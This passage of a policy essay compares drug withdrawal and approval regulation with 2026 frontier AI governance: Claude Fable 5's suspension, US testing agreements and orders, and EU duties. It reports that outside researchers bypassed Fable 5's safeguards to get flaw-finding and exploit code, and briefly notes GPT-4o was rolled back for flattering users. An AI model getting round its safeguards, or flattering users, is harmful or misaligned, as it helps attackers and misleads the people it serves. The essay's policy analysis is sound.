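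Neither method would help much with open weights. A company that runs an open model for its own customers can keep logs, but the developer that published the files may know only how many times people downloaded them. If someone uses a private copy to write malicious code, the first evidence will probably come from the victim, and investigators may never learn which model wrote it.

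## Withdrawing a product already in use

Finding a harm protects people only if someone then limits or stops the product's use. For drugs, this step has often taken years. An AI developer can switch off a model on its own servers in an evening, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded.

### Withdrawal rates and delays

Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, but many later need a serious new warning. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) followed the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 16 of them (2.9 percent) had left the market for safety reasons and 45 (8.2 percent) had gained at least one boxed warning. Allowing for the drugs that had been on sale for only a year or two by then, the researchers estimated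 that within 25 years a new drug has a 4 percent chance of withdrawal and a 20 percent chance of either withdrawal or a new boxed warning.

Of the 748 drugs that Frank and colleagues later studied, 32 (4.3 percent) left the market for safety reasons. According to The Hospitalist, half of the boxed warnings came after the drug had been on sale for 12 years.

Half of the withdrawals that Lasser and colleagues counted came within two years of approval. The 11 drugs that never received a boxed warning were all withdrawn within two and a half years, while the other five received a warning first and stayed on sale for much longer.

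| Drug | Used for | Years from approval to boxed warning | Years from approval to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troglitazone | Diabetes | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Encainide | Irregular heartbeat | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Cisapride | Night-time heartburn | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Astemizole | Allergies | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Terfenadine | Allergies | 8.7 | 12.8 |

The warnings may have delayed some withdrawals by making the problem look solved. But part of the difference comes from the method, because the researchers took the dates of warnings from an annual reference book, and a drug sold for only four months had no time to appear in it. A warning was also a sensible first step for cisapride, astemizole and terfenadine, which were dangerous mainly in combination with other medicines. But a warning works only if doctors follow the label, and they often don't. The FDA had approved cisapride for adults, but many paediatricians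 gave it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked at withdrawals worldwide between 1953 and 2013. A drug's first withdrawal came a median of six years after the first published report of the harm, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. When the first report appeared sooner after launch, regulators and companies did not act on it any faster.

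Part of the delay is reasonable. For 71 percent of the products, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. A randomised trial or a systematic review supported only 7 percent of the decisions. A regulator that acted on every first case report would remove many good drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues could not count such drugs, because they studied only withdrawn ones. The evidence has become stronger over time. Case reports were the main evidence against 85 percent of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but 35 percent of those launched from 2000 to 2008.

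Countries often disagreed about which products to withdraw. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Apart from the worldwide cases, 309 were withdrawn somewhere in Europe and 63 somewhere in Africa. Weak regulation probably explains more of the difference than a lack of alternatives, though a country with few alternatives may have good reason to keep a risky drug. The review cites a World Health Organization finding that only 4 percent of African nations had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety.

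### Steps short of withdrawal

A regulator or company has several milder options, and most of them have a rough equivalent for AI models.

| Step | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Boxed warning, letter to doctors | Published notice of a weakness |
| Narrow the use | Label lists patients who should not take it | Classifiers block some kinds of request |
| Restrict access | Only registered doctors and patients | Only vetted users |
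| Suspend | Sales stop during an investigation | Developer switches the model off for a time |
| Withdraw | Sales end for good | Developer retires the model |

Warnings are much less useful against the misuse of AI than against drug side effects. Doctors who read that a drug damages the liver will try to prevent that harm, but criminals will try to exploit any gap they read about in a model's safeguards. The first useful step against misuse is usually to block some requests.

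Restricting access to a product requires a way to check who is using it. Pharmacies, for example, can check whether a patient is registered for a drug. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so a partial restriction on Fable 5 became a complete shutdown.

### Tysabri

Tysabri (natalizumab) is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the protective coating of nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of trial data. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a presentation by a senior FDA official (Temple, 2014), reports that it reduced relapses by about 68 percent compared with placebo. The effect was large, and patients had few other treatments at the time.

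In February 2005, the FDA learned that two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. One had taken the drug for 28 months and the other for 36. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose by then, but far fewer had taken it for two years, which meant that many more cases might still appear. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended sales and all trials.

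Investigators then re-examined the trial patients and found one more case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, bringing the total to three among about 3,000 people. That suggests a risk of 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. Nobody knew whether the risk would keep rising with longer use.

The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006) describes testimony from patients and relatives at an FDA hearing in March 2006. Anita Smith had died at 46 after 37 doses of the drug. Her family said that her disease had been mild and that nobody had told them the drug could kill her. Barbara Crooks, who was 48 and walked with two canes or used a wheelchair, told the panel that "life is all about trade-offs" and asked for the drug to be made available again.

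People who travel to a hearing are not a representative sample. BioWorld reported that a survey of more than 800 patients found a lot of interest in Tysabri's return, but also uncertainty about being ready to take it. Most said they would consider it under certain conditions.

The advisory panel voted unanimously for the drug's return, and the FDA agreed that June. FDAnews reported that the agency called this "one of the very rare cases" of a drug coming back, and expected more deaths. Under the conditions described in the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Patients needed a brain scan before the first dose and check-ups after three months, six months and every six months after that. Doctors were to use Tysabri alone, and generally only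 when other treatments had failed. These rules would probably have excluded Smith, who had mild disease and was taking another drug that affects the immune system, but allowed someone like Crooks to receive Tysabri.

The deaths continued, but doctors learned who was most at risk. The infection comes from a virus that many people carry. Temple reports that among carriers who had never taken drugs that suppress the immune system, the risk was below 1 in 1,000 during the first two years of treatment, 3 in 1,000 in the next two and 7 in 1,000 in the two after that. For carriers who had taken such drugs, the risk was 13 in 1,000 in the third and fourth years. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reports 246 cases among about 117,000 American patients by 2023, or 2.1 per 1,000. That is twice the 2005 estimate, though within its confidence interval.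 The rate stopped rising in 2016. The researchers, who work for Biogen and a statistics company, attribute this to better sorting of patients by risk.

Tysabri was off the market for 16 months. The suspension gave investigators time to look for more cases before thousands of people reached their second year on the drug, and the manufacturer could lift it once the search was done.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

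Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. Only these safeguards kept ordinary users from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. Before launch, Anthropic, two governments' testers and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

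Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, a task its safeguards should have blocked. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

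On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or remove the models, reportedly within 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone by 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The restriction came ten days after an executive order that set up voluntary testing.

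### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, put more weight on the bypass. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports his statement that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the fault or take the model down, and that "Dario refused". Sacks also found it strange that a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon would call a bypass of its safeguards minor. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

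Anthropic disputes Sacks's version. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without earlier signs of concern. But The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks* reported that, before the launch, officials had asked for a pause and been turned down. The two sides already distrusted each other over military contracts and which foreign companies had received Mythos.

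Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying such a standard would stop every developer from releasing anything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in the company's tests, less capable models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that all eight other models tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same demonstration.

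If those results are right, the suspension prevented very little harm from this bypass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bypass lets attackers do 50 units of harm a week, and that users gain 10 units of benefit a week from having Fable instead of the next best model. If attackers have no other model to use, a suspension prevents 50 units of harm a week, and users lose 10 units of benefit. If attackers could do 48 of those 50 units of harm with other models, the suspension prevents only 2, and users still lose 10.

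Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts largely agreed with it. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the research, said it showed the ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing bugs. Dozens of security experts made the same point in an open letter and noted that the order left out a comparable OpenAI product.

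The government had a better argument than this particular bypass, which was that the next one might expose abilities that no other model had. Outsiders had got past the safeguards within three days of launch, despite thousands of hours of testing. That would justify an urgent investigation. It is a weaker reason to suspend Mythos 5 as well, because only vetted defenders had been given that model, and they lost access to it.

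Critics also objected to how the government had made its decision. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Members of Congress wrote to ask what facts and technical evaluation supported it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The official in charge of export controls later said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

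### The return and its price

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

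Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to detect the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It also acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

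Most of the requests such a classifier blocks will be harmless, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers, and the classifier catches 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then blocks 9,999 harmless requests, about 99 percent of everything it stops. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more damage attackers would have done by using Fable for those 99 requests than they can do with Opus 4.8. For this bypass, by Anthropic's own account, the difference was close to zero.

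Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that debugging is the daily work of defence and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Her criticism applies both to the government, which demanded a fix, and to Anthropic, which chose one that made its product worse for legitimate users. Anthropic had little choice if it wanted the model back quickly, and it can loosen the classifier later.

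The company has also proposed a common scale for judging a bypass. The scale would cover how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A developer could then match its response to the danger, perhaps with a routine repair for a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools and a shutdown for one that works on many targets at the first try.

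### People who depend on a model

When Tysabri's manufacturer stopped sales, the decision affected about 7,000 patients. Fable 5 had far more users after three days, and some businesses had already connected their own software to it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for every tool that might be sending requests to the suspended models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's older models stayed online, but the firm warned that companies might need to check a substitute against their own policies, contracts and industry rules before using it.

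A sudden shutdown can also drive customers to other suppliers. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI launched a new model the next day and cited the ban as proof that American models were unreliable. The Next Web reported that its shares rose 33 percent in one session. To protect itself from another shutdown, a business could run an open model on its own computers, where no developer or government can switch it off. Each withdrawal may therefore somewhat reduce the number of people that later withdrawals can affect.

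Individual users resist losing a model even when its retirement has nothing to do with safety. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many people protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By its own count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

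The protests over GPT-4o resemble the pleas for Tysabri, but they are weaker evidence that the product was good for its users. Trials had measured how many relapses Tysabri prevented. OpenAI had once rolled back GPT-4o for flattering people, and some of the attachment to it may have come from that flattery. The people who most want to keep such a model may include those it harms most. A developer that expects protests may also delay a necessary withdrawal.

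Tysabri patients were also asking to risk their own lives, whereas Fable 5's worst effects would fall on people other than its users. Demand from those users can therefore be evidence of the harm a suspension does, but not of whether the risk is acceptable.

### Copies nobody can recall

When a company withdraws a drug, it stops production, and the remaining stock is eventually used or expires. The weights of an openly released AI model don't expire, and anyone who has them can copy them. The developer can publish a safer version and ask websites to delete the old one, but people who wanted the model for its dangerous abilities will keep the original.

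Developers can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moussouris says that Chinese developers have improved their models partly in this way, and that they continued distilling GPT-5.5 and other models while Fable 5 was offline. Switching off the original stops anyone from collecting more outputs, but it doesn't affect models already trained on them. A distilled copy may also lack the original's safeguards, since the classifiers stay on the original developer's servers.

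Withdrawal in one country has similar limits. The 179 drugs that only one country withdrew could stay on sale elsewhere. Borders make it harder to get tablets from abroad, but they do much less to stop people from downloading an AI model.

The extra harm from a published model can shrink over time, even though the file remains available, as defenders fix the flaws it can find and attackers gain access to better models. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should estimate how long the model would give attackers an advantage and count the harm over that whole period, because it cannot shorten that period once the weights are public.

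### When withdrawal is fast enough

In the release-or-wait example, four more weeks of testing were worthwhile only if a serious defect would do more than 1,600 units of harm in total. Whether the harm exceeds that amount can depend on how long it takes to withdraw the product.

Suppose a defect does 20 units of harm a week and is discovered after 40 weeks. If the developer stops sales at once, the total is 800 units, and releasing early was the right choice. If a dispute keeps the product on sale for another year, the total is 1,840, and the developer should have waited. Makena's withdrawal took 30 months from the FDA's proposal, while Anthropic's took less than five hours from the government's letter. Judged by withdrawal speed alone, the case for early release is much stronger for a hosted model than for a drug.

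But a quick shutdown can't make up for slow detection. At 20 units a week, a defect that nobody notices for 80 weeks reaches 1,600 units before anyone considers switching the product off. Doctors prescribed Vioxx for more than five years before its withdrawal. Some harm also happens before anyone can react. An attacker who found the Fable 5 bypass on the first day would have had three days to use it, and taking the model offline would not undo the theft of a database.

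The power to withdraw a product is also less useful if the people who hold it don't want to use it. Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 on its own, but it thought the bypass was trivial, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to suspend the model. He may well have been right about this bypass, but the case is another reason to set the conditions for withdrawal before launch, because afterwards the developer has customers and revenue to lose.

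The calculation should also include the harm to those customers. If they have built their work around the product and suddenly removing it does them 900 units of harm, total harm rises from 800 units to 1,700, and the developer should have waited after all. The developer can reduce that harm by keeping an older model running and letting customers test it as a substitute before they need it. If this fallback cut the harm from disruption to 300 units, the total would fall to 1,100, and early release would again be the better choice.

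## Who decides, and by what standard

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous Claude Fable 5 was and who had the right to judge. American law gives the FDA that right for drugs but names nobody for AI models, so the developer decides unless officials use some other power, as they did with export controls in June.

### Three arrangements

A country can let developers decide alone whether to release a model, have the government review models but leave the decision to the developer, or forbid release until the government approves. Under all three arrangements, a bad release injures users and bystanders, and a needless delay deprives people who would have benefited. The public bears most of the harm from both errors, but the arrangements differ in what the decision-maker stands to lose.

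| Who decides | What it loses by releasing a bad product | What it loses by holding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Customers, reputation and damages, usually less than the full harm | Sales, and perhaps its lead over rivals |
| Developer, after a government review | The same, and more if it ignored a warning | The same |
| Government | Hearings, bad press, ruined careers | Very little, unless the people waiting are organised |

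These incentives push a developer towards releasing a product too early and an agency towards holding it too long. Officials who can only review a product may share the blame for a release they had no power to stop, which gives them a reason to ask for more than the power to review.

The value of a veto depends on how many products it covers and how often developers would ignore a warning. Suppose developers release 100 models and updates in a year, and five have a serious defect that the developers' own tests missed. Each defect would do 1,200 units of harm, as in the release-or-wait example with the smaller irreversible harm. If the government holds every release for four weeks, users lose 4,000 units of benefit. If its review finds three of the five defects, it prevents 3,600 units of harm, which is less than the benefit users lose.

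Now suppose the government holds only the 20 releases that add a major new ability, and those releases contain four of the five defects. Users lose 800 units of benefit. A review that still finds 60 percent of those four defects prevents 2,880 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 2,080.

An advisory review that found the same defects within the developers' own schedules would do equally well if developers acted on about 72 percent of its findings. That comparison favors the advisory review, because reviewers with less time will find fewer defects. The record of how developers respond is also short and mixed. OpenAI replaced an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported that its refusals were weak. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 although Apollo had been unable to assess it, and reportedly turned down officials who wanted a pause before Fable 5's release.

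### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote the studies of FDA deadlines, tries to clarify what people mean by "an FDA for AI" in a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He defines approval regulation as a veto combined with required experiments. The company must test its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. Many other rules have only one of these parts. Banks undergo stress tests, for example, but Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a product's release.

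The combination leads companies to run more experiments than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is stricter than their own. It also gives a drug company a strong reason not to mislead the agency about its current drug, since the company expects to need approval for its next one, and new drugs earn more than old ones. That incentive might be even stronger for an AI developer that needed approval several times a year.

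Carpenter nonetheless doubts that the drug model would transfer easily to AI. In a paper published later, Carpenter and Ezell argue that it fits poorly for four reasons: the product is hard to define, its harms are largely unknown, those harms can spread, and many organisations share the work of building and running an AI model.

A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, but an AI regulator would have to define which models count as "frontier models." Under a broad definition, every cheap adaptation of an existing model might count as a new product, and reviewers with too many products to check would miss more dangers. Under a narrow one, some dangerous models would escape review. In the example above, a definition that held 20 releases instead of 100 turned a net loss into a net gain. Drug reviewers also rely on statistics from thousands of patients who all took the same drug, while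 testers of an AI model that changes until launch have no fixed product to study.

Carpenter considers unknown harms one of the two biggest obstacles. Drug reviewers know to check for liver damage because pharmacologists spent a century learning which injuries to look for and how to count them. For AI, he proposes "speculative pathology", in which people use war games and written scenarios to describe harms that haven't happened yet. This would guard against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. He adds that a horrifying scenario doesn't by itself justify the strictest rule.

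The problem has eased a little since he wrote. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches gave regulators real events to describe, and a reporting system could begin to count similar ones. But these breaches provide no basis for estimating how likely a model is to help someone release a pathogen.

A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so each country can set its own standard, but someone can use an AI model released in one country to attack a hospital in another. Developers might also move to wherever the rules are cheapest to follow, which makes international agreement more important for AI than for drugs. Even if a regulator refused to approve a model, some of the danger would remain. Carpenter points out that someone could steal an unapproved model and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much risk.

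Carpenter sees enforcement as the other big obstacle. In medicine, the FDA gets help from insurers, who generally won't pay for unapproved treatments, and from licensed doctors. AI has no equivalent, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power, money and electricity that a regulator could probably detect it. Carpenter thought those requirements might leave only a few companies to watch. That still looks plausible for the largest American developers, but it is less helpful for monitoring people who adapt a downloaded model on their own hardware.

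### Starting with something smaller

Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators could learn from lighter rules and better tests, which might remove some of the difficulties with approval, and they don't conclude that governments should give up on it. Carpenter suggests starting with a register of models, possibly with required disclosures, and seeing what officials learn from it. They could then ask how much more they would learn by requiring one more measurement, or how often developers built models without registering them.

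American drug law grew in a similar way. The 1906 law let the government inspect and remove medicines already on sale. Congress added review before sale in 1938 and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter argues that by then the FDA had worked out much of its method for judging effectiveness. He also wonders whether standard jailbreak tests could serve as surrogate endpoints for catastrophic misuse. The record of tumour shrinkage as a surrogate suggests that a regulator would have to keep checking such tests against what happens after release.

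Carpenter expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules because no profession or insurance system has formed around them. Governments can therefore experiment. But he concedes that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from, so learning step by step works best if milder failures come first.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, calling for "earnest consideration" of it for frontier models, but also lists steps that governments should pursue seriously before applying approval to them.

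### Testing agreements and "an FDA drug"

American practice in 2026 began with voluntary testing. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities.

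With five developers covered, CAISI had a good view of frontier AI development in the United States. It had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure abilities that are blocked in the public product. Developers can consider CAISI's test results, but they decide themselves whether to release a model.

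On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested going much further. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said new models that might create vulnerabilities should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA itself doesn't use that standard. It asks only whether a drug's benefits justify its known risks. No series of tests could prove a frontier model safe in Hassett's sense.

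The idea didn't last long. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles played down the remark inside the administration. Another adviser argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone.

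### The June order

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order in May that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, but the White House dropped the plan because of fears that the order would slow innovation. The version Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

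The difference matters when developers release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If each model had become ready for review on its actual release date, a 90-day review of GPT-6 Astra would still have been running when GPT-6.2 Astra was ready.

Under the review set up by the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

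News reports, including Michigan Public's, described this as 30 days before public release. The actual wording counts back from release to trusted partners, which could give officials more time. If a developer gave trusted partners a model three weeks before the public, officials could have it 51 days before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that gave officials two days would also comply. The EU code, by contrast, suggests a minimum of 20 business days.

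The order is also narrow, and would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. It states that nothing in it authorizes compulsory licensing. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer has no right to a decision by a given date or to an explanation.

Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how voluntary the arrangement would be. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* stresses that the government has no veto and developers control the timing of release, but warns that the terms could end up in government contracts and industry rules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but points to the lasting procedures it creates, including the classified tests.

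### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

The first big test came later that month, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

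OpenAI agreed, and the restricted release ran from 26 June to 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that the company would work with officials on something more sustainable.

OpenAI had no legal duty to accept the government's request. But Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause before launching Fable 5, and three days after the launch the government used export controls to shut the model down. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later. Fear may not explain its decision, since Axios' source said the company had been working with officials since before the Fable order. Still, any developer could see that refusing might lead to a similar order, which made such a request hard to treat as optional.

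The 13-day restriction probably did little harm to most customers, who still had OpenAI's older models. What it achieved is harder to judge, because the administration requested it while still building its framework for testing models and had no published standard that GPT-5.6 could pass or fail.

They were also watching only one of the places where the model could do damage. OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol in its own hacking evaluations at the time, and the main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July, the day before the restriction ended. A list of approved customers could not have stopped it. A government would need some oversight of internal deployment to catch that kind of failure, and a review timed to a release doesn't provide that either.

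### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. On 7 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remained confidential.

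On 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to release the White House's framework for reviewing AI models. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), supports the administration's aim of making AI innovative and safe but argues that the framework "must be public". The next day, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released it.

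The arrangement remained unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for Britain. Its AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in time for OpenAI's September system card, and is one of the few outside testers that publish their own detailed results. If the US government restricted the institute's access, the public would lose some of the best evidence it has about new models, and American officials would lose a check on their own tests.

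### The September accord

Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight and to internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

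The administration showed little interest in a licensing law that day. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies "instead of regulating" them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

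Outside audits would still improve on a company checking its own work, if auditors could publish their findings. But an auditor who depends on the company for access and payment has a reason to be lenient, and a voluntary accord gives nobody the power to act when an audit finds problems.

### European duties without an approval gate

The EU requires more of developers than the United States does, but it doesn't make them wait for permission to release a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice promise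 to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before release.

Once the model is on the market, the developer must report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

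| | US drugs | US frontier models | EU frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company test before release? | Yes | Not under the June order | Yes |
| Must it wait for approval? | Yes | No, though officials have asked for limits | No |
| Are the main criteria public? | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Can the government order withdrawal? | Yes | No general power; it used export controls in June | Yes |

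WilmerHale judges the American order "materially less prescriptive" than the European rules. But the American government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, before European officials had gained their enforcement powers. A developer that follows the European rules has a better idea of what officials can ask for, but the Commission's power to withdraw a model applies mainly after release, when it would be too late to withdraw open weights.

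### The case against required approval

Opponents of a mandatory system can cite the events of 2026 to show how it could be misused. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military contracts when officials acted against Fable 5. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the decision, but officials gave so little technical explanation that outsiders can't rule it out. A permanent veto would give every administration the same opportunity to punish a critic or favour a friend, several times a year.

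Review powers also tend to grow. Tech Policy Press reports that David Sacks, the presidential adviser who later defended the Fable order, worried in May that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory, even after the draft order had ruled out mandatory licensing. The request to OpenAI in June suggests that his concern was reasonable.

The older objection to requiring approval is that it would delay releases. An agency that is blamed for bad approvals but hardly ever for slow ones will tend to ask for more tests. It would hold back American companies' models while foreign developers kept publishing weights that anyone could download. Some critics would rely instead on lawsuits, professional duties of care and self-regulation. Carpenter thinks they may be right, but notes that drug companies face both approval and lawsuits, so a country can use both.

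These are serious objections, but politics and secrecy are at least as bad under the informal system. A statute could require officials to give reasons, set deadlines and let companies appeal. The June order provides none of these. Someone who fears arbitrary government should therefore object to the informal system too, and might prefer a narrow law.

### The case for an outside judge

The strongest reason to take the decision away from developers is that they profit from releasing their products. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

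Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere. A company that believes it is the most careful developer has a reason to think its own models should come out first. Its staff also built the model and designed many of the tests, so they may miss the same fault in both.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. He says embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see evidence that testers with three days and access through a programming interface would miss, including internal warnings like the ones OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something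 looks wrong.

A law that applied to every developer would also ease the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. The law might also favor Anthropic over new competitors, because a large company can more easily afford evaluators and auditors. That is a reason to exempt small developers whose models are well behind the frontier, but a weak reason to let the largest developers judge themselves.

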